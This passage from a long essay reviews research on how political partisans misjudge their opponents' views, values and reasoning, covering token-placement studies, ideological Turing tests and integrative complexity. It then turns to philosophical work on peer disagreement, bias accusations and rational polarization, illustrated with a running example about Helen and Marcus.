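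The tokens show where people think a party's average lies and how widely they think its members' views are spread. In the study that best represented American adults, people were about right on the averages overall. Individuals erred in both directions, but each party's errors about the other party's average nearly canceled out. However, people placed the tokens much too close together. The table shows, in scale points, how much they underestimated the standard deviation of each party's views.

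| Party whose views people guessed | Democrats' underestimate | Republicans' underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Republicans | 1.46 | 1.55 |

Opponents' real positions were spread more than twice as widely as people thought. Suppose four opponents stand at 3, 6, 9 and 10, and Helen guesses 5, 7, 8 and 8. She gets the average right, at 7, but the standard deviation is 1.2 for her guesses and 2.7 for the real positions. Her guesses leave out both the fiercest opponent, at 10, and the one who nearly agrees with her, at 3.

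The errors about people's own party were almost as large, so this mistake does little to explain why opponents seem *more* alike than allies.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why participants bunched their 20 tokens together and made each party look uniform. They spread the tokens out when they guessed how much Americans and Canadians liked blue or pink, and bunched them when they guessed what die-hard fans thought of two rival baseball teams. Offering people money for accuracy also didn't change how widely they spread the tokens for the parties.

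Asking people for a single number for each party, as is usual, seems to make the parties look further apart. In one experiment, Dias's group randomly assigned people to answer this way or to place tokens. The single numbers put the average Democrat and the average Republican 5.7 to 6.4 points apart, while the tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 points apart, compared with a real gap of 3.0 to 3.7. People who placed tokens tended to put down the extreme ones first, so someone who has to give one quick number may be describing the first opponent who comes to mind. Lelkes says in a talk on this research, *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans’ attitudes*, that inattentive participants also inflate the apparent extremity.

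Dias and colleagues conclude that partisans don't consistently exaggerate how extreme the average member of a party is. This experiment supports that conclusion less clearly than their representative study does. If we take the middle of each range, using tokens removed only about two-fifths of the exaggeration, and participants still placed the parties more than 1.5 points too far apart. The results of the two studies may differ because this experiment's participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, while the real positions came from the representative study.

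The students in the Howard Beach study also guessed averages, so some of their exaggeration may have come from the first examples they thought of. Such exaggeration could still do harm, because if Helen thinks of the fiercest opponent first, she may judge Marcus by that person.

People may also misjudge how partisans feel about the other party more than where they stand on policy. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance*, which reports four studies with 7,082 participants, found that both Democrats and Republicans thought their own side was more extreme than it was. The largest errors were about intolerance, such as opposition to friendships with members of the other party.

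The members of a party can hold varied opinions without any of them having mixed feelings. If half were at 0 on a 10-point scale and half were at 10, the party would be as divided as possible, and every member would hold an extreme view. The token studies show that people are wrong to think their opponents are all alike, but they don't show how many doubts each opponent has.

### Which values opponents hold

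A person can be torn about the graduate's offer only if they care about at least two things that conflict. If Helen thinks Marcus doesn't care about disadvantaged students, she will assume that turning down the money was easy for him. Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006), in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, found that people often wrongly think their opponents reject a value, especially one they care about deeply themselves.

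The researchers asked 125 pro-choice and 74 pro-life students at the University of Iowa how they felt about four values, from −5 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favor). The students also guessed how a typical person on the other side would answer.

| Value | Pro-choice students | Pro-life students' guess about them | Pro-life students | Pro-choice students' guess about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
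| A woman's right to decide about reproduction | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Freedom from government interference in private life | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| The value of human life | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| A moral code of sexual responsibility | 1.8 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Pro-choice students said the first two values mattered more to their position, and pro-life students said the last two did. On average, each side misjudged its opponents' views more on the pair it cared about more. Pro-life students thought their opponents barely favored the value of human life, but pro-choice students favored it almost as strongly as pro-life students did. Pro-choice students thought their opponents were slightly against freedom from government interference, but pro-life students were in favor of it.

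Chambers's group suggest that each side thinks about the dispute in terms of its own values. A pro-life student who opposes abortion because she values human life may conclude that people who disagree with her don't value it, overlooking the possibility that they do but give more weight to something else. Some of the disagreement was real, since the two sides were about four points apart on a woman's right to decide.

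These ratings are limited because almost anybody will say they favor the value of human life, and saying so requires no sacrifice. A student who rated it at 4 might never let it affect a decision. The researchers showed that people underestimate how many values they share with opponents, but did not show how much each side would give up for those values.

In a smaller study, with 88 students, Democrats guessed that Republicans' support for funding public education was 1.1 on the same scale, when it was actually 3.8. Republicans also underestimated Democrats' support for crime prevention and a strong military, but by less. Politically neutral students saw less disagreement over each party's core values than that party's members did, and their estimates were more accurate. This conflicts with the Howard Beach study, in which neutral students exaggerated as much as the other students. Perhaps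 taking a side distorts people's ideas about values more than their ideas about how others will interpret an event, but the smaller study had only about 30 students in each group.

Chambers's group also surveyed 361 members of pro-choice organizations. Despite having heard many of their opponents' arguments, these members thought opponents were even more hostile to a woman's right to decide than the pro-choice students did (−3.4 compared with −1.9). They may have been right about the opponents they usually meet, who are probably pro-life activists. The researchers surveyed no pro-life activists, so they couldn't check this.

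*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) found a similar mistake about compassion. It asked 2,212 visitors to a research website what matters when deciding whether something is right or wrong. Participants answered some questions as themselves and some as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. They were right that liberals give more weight than conservatives to whether someone suffers harm, but they exaggerated the difference. They guessed that typical conservatives would rate concerns about harm at 2.5 on a six-point scale. Conservatives rated them at 3.4, and even the most conservative participants rated them at 3.2.

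People imagined a typical conservative who cared less about harm than real extreme conservatives did, so they weren't just thinking of the extremists. Liberals underestimated how much conservatives cared by the most, but moderates and even conservatives underestimated it too. If Helen sees conservatives the same way, she will find it hard to imagine that Marcus hesitated because of the 100 students who might lose their places.

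### Passing for an opponent

An ideological Turing test measures whether people can state an opposing view well enough to pass for people who hold it. The economist Bryan Caplan named it in 2011 after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human, but psychologists had tried something similar decades earlier.

In 1972 Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that typical hawks and doves on campus would endorse. Other hawks then judged the hawk statements, and other doves judged the dove statements. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes Clark McCauley's summary of the results. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements by doves as too extreme, and 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 by hawks and 8 of the 40 by fellow doves. So doves exaggerated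 hawks' views somewhat, hawks barely exaggerated doves' views, and both groups sometimes wrote statements that their own side rejected.

In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans found less understanding of opponents. He gave supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health insurance law of 2010, an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against it accurately. He used language-processing algorithms to measure their biases and blind spots. Partisans had only a limited ability to imitate their opponents. Unlike the doves, they generally made the other side's arguments sound *less* extreme than the real ones. More politically sophisticated people described their own side's arguments more accurately, but not their opponents'.

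Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols report a more encouraging result in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019 they asked 902 partisans to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned more for correctly judging which were real.

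The readers did no better than chance at telling impostors from genuine writers, even when the statements supposedly came from their own party. They also thought the impostors sounded just as partisan as the genuine writers, so the impostors didn't succeed by writing vague or lukewarm statements. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as weak ones, and having friends and family in the other party made little or no difference.

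Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, studied British disputes over veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. For each dispute, 100 people on each side gave three reasons a supporter might offer and three an opponent might offer. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with these reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on.

An imitation passed the main test if a rater from the side it imitated agreed with it at least as much as that side agreed, on average, with its own members' reasons. The average was rounded to the nearest point. An imitation passed a stricter test only if the rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

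| Case that people argued | Average rating of supporters' own reasons | Average rating of opponents' imitations | Imitations that passed | Imitations that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.0 | 5.8 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.5 | 4.5 | 71% | 32% |
| For vaccines | 6.0 | 5.2 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | 5.6 | 5.0 | 54% | 49% |
| For Brexit | 5.2 | 5.0 | 66% | 44% |
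| Against Brexit | 5.1 | 4.9 | 64% | 46% |

The 71% pass rate for the case against veganism is less impressive than it looks, because non-vegans didn't agree much with one another's reasons, so an imitation could pass with a rating of 4, meaning "neither agree nor disagree". Any pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many genuine reasons would have passed, so the average ratings are a better guide. On veganism and Brexit, imitations did almost as well as genuine reasons, scoring at most 0.3 points lower. On vaccines, the gap was larger, at 0.6 to 0.8 points.

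### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Yeomans's participants had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations, just as the readers of the party statements did. A statistical model used by Mastroianni's group sorted about 70% of those statements correctly, so the impostors' writing differed from the genuine statements in ways that readers missed. Yeomans compared texts by algorithm, which is a stricter test than fooling a reader, so people could easily fail his test and pass Mastroianni's.

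Some of the tasks were also easier. Nearly every American knows which party wants to limit immigration and can write 100 words from that, but a health insurance law with many parts gives people more to get wrong. Yeomans also asked for the most common arguments, while Brand's participants only needed reasons that opponents would accept. Helen could pass Brand's test on the graduate's offer with a reason that Marcus agrees with but has never thought important.

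Unlike participants in Turing's original test, the writers didn't have to answer questions. A reader who commented on Mastroianni's post objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican". If Marcus asked an impostor what changes would make the plan acceptable to him, she might not know what to say. Longer statements might expose more impostors too. But Mastroianni's group point out that genuine partisans might also struggle to write 1,000 convincing words, and might look suspicious under questioning.

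A bonus for sounding genuine also gives writers a good reason to leave out insults and exaggeration. The test therefore shows how well people can describe their opponents when they try, which may be much better than how they picture them during an argument. Similarly, the people who placed tokens for Dias's group came up with more moderate opponents after thinking of the extreme ones.

Brand's participants had no such bonus, and many added sarcastic or insulting remarks about their opponents. One described people who refused the vaccine as "idiots" who thought it would make them magnetic. The researchers took out the insults and put the reasons into the first person before anyone rated them. This kept the raters from guessing who had written what, but also removed some of the best evidence of what the writers thought of their opponents.

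### Knowing the reasons but missing the doubts

Helen could pass all these tests and still think Marcus's reasoning is crude. She might write, "It's unfair to tell a poor student that she can't have a place because she is white," and Marcus would fully agree. But she could also believe that he has never considered anything else, that he got the idea from his friends, and that no evidence would change his mind. A list of reasons doesn't show how much weight he gives each one or what he thinks counts against them.

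In Brand's study, people who passed a test of stating their opponents' reasons thought only slightly better of those opponents in most comparisons. On Brexit, an estimated 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 58% of those who passed the main test disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56% of those who failed. The gap was larger with a stricter test, at 70% and 44%. People who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

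Mastroianni's group concludes that the two parties seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. That may be true of the main arguments, but none of these studies tested whether people also recognize their opponents' doubts. Researchers could test this by asking Helen to write down what she thinks troubles Marcus about his own position, then asking the plan's other opponents whether they have the same worries.

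### How to score an argument

Integrative complexity is a score for how far a text recognizes different aspects of a question or different ways of seeing it (differentiation) and how far it connects them (integration). Trained scorers, who usually don't know who produced the text, rate each paragraph from 1 to 7. Integration requires differentiation, since a text that mentions only one consideration has nothing to connect (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992, *Conceptual/integrative complexity*).

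Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, gives sample statements for four of the levels, summarized here:

| Score | What the paragraph does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies a single consideration | Britain has lived beyond its means and must cut back. "It is as straightforward as that." |
| 3 | Recognizes several considerations without connecting them | The economy needs limits on wage increases, but imposing them in full would be political suicide. |
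| 5 | Explains how the considerations are related | The opposition attacked a bill in public to please its supporters, but worked to improve it in committee because it knew the bill would pass. |
| 7 | Relates several considerations and explains how the relations change | Welfare spending competes with help for business. The right balance depends on the pound, trade and unemployment, so priorities differ from year to year. |

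If Marcus says only that setting places aside by race is unfair, his statement would probably score 1, however long he has thought about it. The score applies to a text, and the same person can produce texts with very different scores. Suedfeld and colleagues report that writing tends to score higher than speech, and that people score higher when they have had time to plan. Fatigue and time pressure probably lower scores.

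A high score also doesn't mean that the writer is right or has doubts. Tetlock points out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith both made highly complex arguments for opposite economic systems. A person can connect many considerations and still be completely certain of the conclusion.

### Is one side really simpler?

In 1967 the political scientist Robert Putnam and two assistants confidentially interviewed members of the British Parliament. Tetlock had scorers rate ten paragraphs from each of 89 interviews and divided the politicians into four groups. Moderate socialists, who wanted somewhat more public control of the economy, scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists, who wanted to nationalize all major industries, and extreme conservatives, who opposed any government intervention in the economy, scored lowest and did not differ significantly from each other.

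Moderates in either party would therefore have been right, on average, to think that the other party's extremists argued more simply than moderates like themselves. But extreme socialists would have been wrong to think that their group argued more subtly than extreme conservatives, and moderate conservatives would have been wrong to think that theirs argued more subtly than moderate socialists.

Tetlock explains the order by how people rank freedom and equality, which often conflict in economic policy. Someone who cares far more about one can settle most questions by playing down the other, while someone who cares about both has to work out how each policy would affect each value and how much of one to give up for the other. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, Tetlock assumed that moderate socialists weighted the two values most equally. On this account, being on the left or near the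 center matters only because it affects how closely a person's values compete.

If Tetlock is right, people who misjudge their opponents' values will also misjudge how complex the opponents' arguments are likely to be. A pro-life student who thinks pro-choice people care little about human life has no reason to expect them to weigh it against a woman's right to decide.

An earlier study by Tetlock found that very conservative United States senators made less complex speeches than their moderate and liberal colleagues. But politicians may simplify their speeches to win support, and the Senate had no far-left members to compare them with. The British interviews were better on both points, though they came from a single group of politicians in one year.

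*Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate* cites other studies in which conservative politicians, bloggers and ordinary citizens used less complex language than liberals. Some of these researchers counted certain kinds of words, such as negations and conjunctions. Counting words allows them to study far more text, but Suedfeld and colleagues doubt that mechanical measures of writing style can replace trained scorers.

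Conway, Gornick and colleagues (2015), in *Are Conservatives Really More Simple‐Minded than Liberals?*, suspected that the difference between the two groups depended on the topics researchers had chosen. They tested this in four studies with more than 2,500 participants. In one, they slightly changed a standard dogmatism questionnaire to cover a liberal subject, and liberals scored as significantly more dogmatic.

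Another study scored the complexity of what nearly 1,500 students wrote about various issues. According to Hot Air's *Study* (2016), a post on a conservative blog, conservatives wrote more complexly about the death penalty, socialism and refugees, and liberals about premarital sex, alcohol and whether the Bible is true. Overall, liberals' writing was no more complex than conservatives'.

Conway's group also scored statements from the 2004 presidential debates between George W. Bush, a Republican, and John Kerry, a Democrat. Reason's *Liberals Are Simple-Minded* reports that Bush's statements were more complex on religion, terrorism, stem cells, health care and affirmative action, while Kerry's were more complex on Iraq, other foreign policy, the economy, abortion and education. The group scored only five paragraphs per topic, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. But they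 show how someone could make either candidate look like the simple one by choosing a single topic.

Conway writes in *Are conservatives really simple-minded?* (In-Mind) that this research had over six times as many participants as all the earlier work combined. He adds that most of the earlier work studied elites and rarely separated one topic from another. But he admits that he doesn't know for sure, and that some of his own research on American presidents suggests conservatives may be simpler in general.

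Research still finds some differences between left and right in general habits of thought. *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives* reports that social conservatives tend to be less reflective than social liberals, with the difference concentrated in social rather than economic attitudes. But a person's usual style of thinking is a poor guide to how well they understand a particular dispute. An unreflective farmer may know more about how farm subsidies go wrong than a reflective person who has never thought much about them.

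How extreme people's views are seems a somewhat better guide to how simply they think than whether they are on the left or right. The British politicians at both ends scored lowest, and in the research on belief superiority, Americans toward both ends felt surest that their own views were the correct ones. Strength of feeling may matter too. According to Reason, Conway's group found liberals and conservatives almost equally simple on topics they felt strongly about. If so, people may make their simplest arguments about the issues they care about most, which are also the ones on which opponents are most likely to be listening.

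*Argumentative Complexity of Abortion Discourse* scored the complexity of public statements by pro-choice and pro-life organizations from July 1989 to May 1991, and found it similarly low on both sides. A supporter of either side who thought the other's statements were simple would have been right, but her own side's were about as simple.

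## When is it reasonable to think one's own view is the more careful one?

Helen may have thought harder about the graduate's offer than Marcus has. Whether it is reasonable for her to believe so depends on her evidence. Her most readily available evidence is that her view feels careful, but Marcus's view feels careful to him too. Being careful here means considering the main points on both sides and judging them by the same standards.

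### What the feeling is worth

The case against trusting the feeling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Helen and Marcus each feel that they have thought carefully about the plan.
2. Each of them would probably feel this even if they had been careless.
3. If people would have a feeling whether or not it was accurate, having it is only weak evidence that it is accurate.
4. So the feeling alone gives neither of them much reason to think they have been careful.

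Research on the bias blind spot supports the second premise, since it suggests that careless and careful people find much the same thing when they examine their own thinking.

Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless people argue about the plan, and 95 of the careful ones and 85 of the careless ones believe they are careful. Of the 180 people who believe this, 95 are right, or about 53%. That is barely higher than the 50% of the whole group who are careful, so the belief is only weak evidence of care. Lacking the belief is stronger evidence of carelessness, because only 5 of the 20 people who lack it are careful.

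Those numbers are invented, but a real survey gives a similar answer. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, cites a 1977 study in which 94% of college teachers rated their work as above average. If "average" means the median, at most half of all the teachers could have been above it, so the chance that a teacher who gave that rating was right was at most 50/94, which is also about 53%.

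Feeling careful is even weaker evidence when two people compare themselves. Suppose exactly one of Helen and Marcus is careful. The chance that both feel careful is 0.95 × 0.85, whichever of them it is. Once Helen learns that Marcus feels as careful as she does, their feelings give her no evidence about which of them is careful.

Ballantyne borrows an analogy from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet knows that thin air can impair her judgment without her noticing. Her fuel calculations would look fine to her whether or not her judgment was impaired, so she needs something like an oxygen detector before she can trust them. In an experiment published in 1919, two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump lowered the air pressure. When onlookers saw that the men had turned blue and could hardly stand, they let air back in, and one of the men wrote an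 indignant note complaining that somebody had turned the tap.

Helen has less reason to doubt her judgment than the pilot does, because thin air affects nearly everyone, while a person may well be unbiased about a particular question. The argument also doesn't undermine her other evidence. If she has read three reports on similar plans and Marcus has read none, that is a reason to think she is better informed, however the two of them feel.

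### Can disagreement itself show bias?

Helen might give another reason to think Marcus is biased: he keeps getting things wrong. This sounds like naive realism, but the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that such reasoning can be sound, and that rationality often requires us to think that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology.

His definition of bias helps explain why. According to *Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly thinks that to be biased is to depart systematically, rather than at random, from a norm or standard of correctness. Suppose Helen and Marcus each estimate how many students graduated under ten earlier plans, and his estimate is lower than hers every time. If Helen has good reason to trust her estimates, she has good reason to think all ten of his were too low. If his errors were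 equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of that would be (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. She can reasonably conclude that something is pulling his estimates down, even if she has no idea what.

Marcus can reason in the same way and conclude that something is pulling Helen's estimates up. Each then has a reason to think the other is biased, and both may be right. If the true figures lie halfway between their estimates, each has detected the other's bias and missed their own.

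So Helen's accusation can be reasonable, but she can't use it to defend her estimates, because she had to assume they were accurate to make it. Ballantyne calls this mistake dogmatic dismissal, and points out that it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including those who know far more. The argument also requires a pattern of errors, because a single disagreement about the graduate's offer could be an ordinary mistake by either of them.

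Kelly thinks it also matters who is actually unbiased. If the true figures are close to Helen's, he would say that she is generally in a better position to keep her view than Marcus is to keep his, even though Marcus makes the same accusation. The reviewer objects with the example of a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. The man is blindfolded and spun around, and he points north ten times in a row, but nobody tells him the results. He is reliable, but the reviewer thinks he is no more rational in believing he is pointing north than someone who guesses.

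Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, also objects that Kelly doesn't take the "new evil demon" intuition seriously. The intuition is that if a demon fed someone perfect illusions, their beliefs would be as reasonable as ours, because everything would seem the same to them.

Kelly may be right that an unbiased Helen is more likely to *know* how the earlier plans turned out. But that doesn't help her find out whether she is unbiased, since Marcus would also say that he is the unbiased one. Kelly suspects that in these matters "the rich get richer". People who start with accurate views tend to choose good sources and become more accurate, while those who start with biased views tend to trust bad sources and get worse. Both groups would think they had chosen their sources well.

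### When opponents are equally qualified

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people who disagree know they are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally familiar with the evidence and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who remembers the family piano being in the living room, while their sister remembers it being in the den. If the sister's memory is generally as good as theirs, her answer is a good reason for them to doubt their own.

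In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick wrote that when two judgments conflict "there must be error somewhere", and asked what follows if we have no more reason to suspect error in the other person's mind than in our own.

David Christensen and Elga have defended conciliatory views, on which people in this position should become less confident. Under one version, the Equal Weight View, they should split the difference. If Helen is 80% sure that most students under the plan would graduate, and Marcus, her peer, is 20% sure, both should move to 50%.

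*Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (Christensen, 2011) defends a principle of independence, on which conciliatory views partly depend. Under this principle, Helen must set aside the reasoning they disagree about when she judges how reliable Marcus is. She may say that he was tired or hadn't read the report, but not that he must have made a mistake because most students would obviously graduate.

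In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, Kelly (2010) argues that the Equal Weight View leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a figure of 20%, but both misread it, and Helen says 80% while Marcus says 90%. Splitting the difference gives 85%, which seems reasonable on the Equal Weight View even though only their two mistakes support it. On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, they should weigh the original evidence as well as the disagreement. So if Helen read the evidence correctly and Marcus didn't, she should move less than he does.

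A conciliationist can reply that splitting the difference is the right response only to the disagreement, and can't repair earlier mistakes. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* mentions other problems with conciliatory views. One is that people's beliefs may come to follow other people's opinions, and another is that disagreement is so common that people may be left with little to be confident about.

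Kelly seems right that a person who has read the evidence well has better support for their view than one who hasn't. But this gives Helen less guidance than it appears to, because she and Marcus both think they have read it well. The independence principle is the safer rule for someone who doesn't know whether she has read the evidence well, because it stops her from deciding who is more careful by repeating her side of the argument.

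Political opponents can often avoid this problem by denying that they are peers. Helen may know, for example, that she wasn't tired or joking when she gave her answer, but she can't be sure about Marcus. Such private information could matter in a dispute about a piano. But the philosopher Diego Machuca argues that people in real disputes rarely know enough about their own reliability, or their opponents', for such information to favor their own side.

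Marcus's abilities may not settle the matter either. *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* discusses a problem raised by Bjørn Hallsson. If more able and better-informed people also do more motivated reasoning, Marcus's ability is a reason both to take him seriously and to distrust him. The evidence for that link is mixed, but where the link holds, it applies to Helen's abilities too.

### Accusing an opponent of bias

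The easiest way to deny that someone is a peer is to call them biased, and even philosophers do this. Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick discussed politics at length and never agreed. According to Ballantyne, Putnam kept his own views and concluded that Nozick's emotions and judgments prevented him from seeing certain things about politics.

Ballantyne asks when such a conclusion is justified. In an example he takes from Christensen, you are at a contest for young musicians and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own, because parents are seldom impartial about their children. But if he is also a professional judge, trained to resist favoritism toward his own students, that training might cancel out the bias. So besides looking for reasons why an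 opponent might be biased, we should look for reasons why they might not be, and Ballantyne doubts that we usually do.

People can also argue that because they are unbiased, an opponent must be biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton wrote that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, which lets him discount some of their disagreement. Ballantyne replies that, given research on the bias blind spot, Fumerton can't assume he has more self-knowledge without independent evidence that he is an exception.

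Sometimes the evidence is so strong that anyone who knows it and still disagrees must be reasoning badly. Ballantyne mentions members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the planet from space. The evidence in political disputes is rarely that strong. He concludes that we can dismiss opponents as biased much less often than we would like, and should hold many controversial views less confidently as a result.

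Helen can use his argument as a test. If she thinks Marcus is biased because nearly all his friends dislike racial preferences, she should ask what her own friends think. If nearly all of them favor such preferences, she has the same reason to suspect herself of bias. She can still accuse him of bias, but the accusation no longer gives her a reason to prefer her own view.

### How fair reasoners can move apart

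Several philosophers and economists have shown that two people can see the same evidence, both reason fairly about it, and still end up further apart.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) considers people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. He imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates, who is sure that humans have no immortal souls. Socrates argues that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he dislikes its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But suppose his doubts make him study the argument harder, and he finds that Socrates has used one word in two senses. He wouldn't have found the flaw if he had agreed with the conclusion, but the flaw is real, so he is right to reject the argument.

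The same thing can happen with explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor. A supporter of the death penalty can think of only two explanations, deterrence and coincidence, and finds deterrence four times as likely. She should be 80% sure that deterrence explains the difference. An opponent agrees about that ratio but looks harder and realizes that the first state may have an older population, which he finds as likely an explanation as deterrence. If only one of the three explanations can be right, he should give deterrence 4/9, or about 44%. They have the same statistics, and each may be reasoning well from the explanations they have thought of.

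Kelly compares this with science, where researchers spend more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it. He doesn't think this makes them unreasonable. But over the years, people who treat evidence this way find more and more flaws in their opponents' arguments while overlooking similar flaws in their own. Kelly compares them to someone who hears about a man called Leopold only from a person who passes on the bad stories and leaves out the good ones. The listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold only until they learn that the good stories are being left out. Kelly therefore thinks that people who know about this habit should be less confident in their long-held views.

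He was trying to explain the famous finding that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart, which later research has mostly failed to support. But his advice depends only on the better-supported finding that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly.

#### Searching for something you may not find

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that people can predict which way their opinions will drift and still be rational. His explanation depends on ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that has no obvious rational response. Searching for something often produces ambiguous evidence, because finding it is clear evidence, but failing to find it may mean only that you missed it.

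A word puzzle illustrates the idea. Someone tosses a coin and shows Helen a row of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, the letters can form a word, and if it landed tails, they can't. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. A quarter of the time, then, she finds a word and is certain of heads. The rest of the time she finds nothing, and if she knew how good she was at these puzzles, she should lower her confidence in heads to one third. Her average confidence would stay where it began:

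(0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × ⅓) = 0.5.

But she may not know how likely she was to spot this particular word, so it is unclear how far her confidence should fall. Suppose she lowers it only to 45%. Her average confidence in heads is then (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.45), or about 0.59, so she can expect to become more confident of heads. Yet looking has made her more accurate. If we measure error as the squared distance between her confidence and the truth, her average error falls from 0.25 to about 0.18 (0.15 when the coin landed heads and 0.20 when it landed tails). Someone whose puzzles had a word only after tails would tend to become more confident that the same coin landed tails.

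These numbers are only an illustration of what Dorst means when he attributes polarization to uneven gains in accuracy. If Helen searches unwelcome reports for flaws and Marcus searches the reports she likes, each will find some real flaws. Neither will know how much to conclude from searches that turn up nothing. Dorst reports an experiment that supports this account, and uses simulations to show that it could explain confirmation bias and the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme.

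*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Dorst's view breaks a basic rule of probability, which is that if you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today. In the puzzle, a critic can say that 45% was too high. Dorst's argument works only if it is rational for Helen to be unsure of the right number, which is plausible for her first few puzzles. But after a hundred, she could work out how often she misses words and correct for it. Someone who has been arguing about politics for decades may be able to make a similar correction.

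Dorst also concedes in an essay for Phenomenal World that he can't show that people's actual habits are rational, only that they could be. Still, he has a good reply to anyone who thinks people rely on gut feeling in politics. He says in SciTechDaily that anyone who thinks this ought to say the same about how they formed their own political beliefs.

#### Learning that two questions go together

The economist Tuval Danenberg shows in *Bayesian Polarization* (2026) that the same evidence can push two people apart on two questions at once, even if both follow the usual rules of probability. On a single yes-or-no question, the same evidence can't push them in opposite directions if they agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be under either answer, because it multiplies both people's odds by the same number.

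Suppose Helen and Marcus are unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy are best. They then learn that either the liberal policy is best on both questions or the conservative policy is, but nothing they learn favors either side. The table gives the probabilities implied by Danenberg's example.

| What is best | Helen before | Helen after | Marcus before | Marcus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
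| Liberal policy on both | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| One liberal, one conservative | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Conservative policy on both | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

Helen at first thinks the liberal economic policy has a 62.5% chance of being best (37.5% plus half of the 50% for mixed answers), and afterwards a 75% chance. Marcus goes from 37.5% to 25%. The same happens with immigration. They have moved apart on both questions without making any mistake, and both have given up the mixed answers that made their views look less ideological.

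Danenberg shows that such a split can last even if the two people receive evidence of this kind forever, unless the evidence eventually reveals the right answer to each question. He also proves that some stronger kinds of polarization are impossible for people who reason this way.

The result shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. In the example, Helen and Marcus learn that the *correct* policies go together, whereas in real life people mostly learn that certain opinions go together. If most people who are liberal about taxes are also liberal about immigration, that might be because the same facts support both views, or just because one party holds both. Danenberg doesn't try to explain where the evidence comes from, so the example doesn't show whether real voters have had good reason to give up mixed views.

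### Careful is not the same as correct

If fair reasoners can move further apart in their views, some careful people will end up with false beliefs. A short, unqualified view can also be true. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, since a runner has to cover half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on without end. The simple view that things move was still a better answer than his subtle argument, and Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries were right to reject the argument even though they probably couldn't say what was wrong with it.

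Qualifications can also protect a false view. Someone who believes the earth is flat has to explain away photographs from space, ships that sail around the world, and other evidence. The resulting theory may be far more elaborate than the belief that the earth is round, but each addition is there only to save the theory.

Qualifications that weaken a claim make it more likely to be true, while details that add to it usually make it less likely. "The plan would help many of its students" is more likely to be true than "The plan would help all of its students", because it claims less. Suppose Helen has to explain why similar plans failed elsewhere. She says that this plan would help, that the others failed for lack of tutoring, and that this university would provide enough of it. If each part independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about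 34%. Her answer sounds more careful than "The plan would help", but it is less likely to be right. Healy's complaint about nuance for its own sake would apply if she had added the details only to sound thoughtful.

### Better evidence than the feeling

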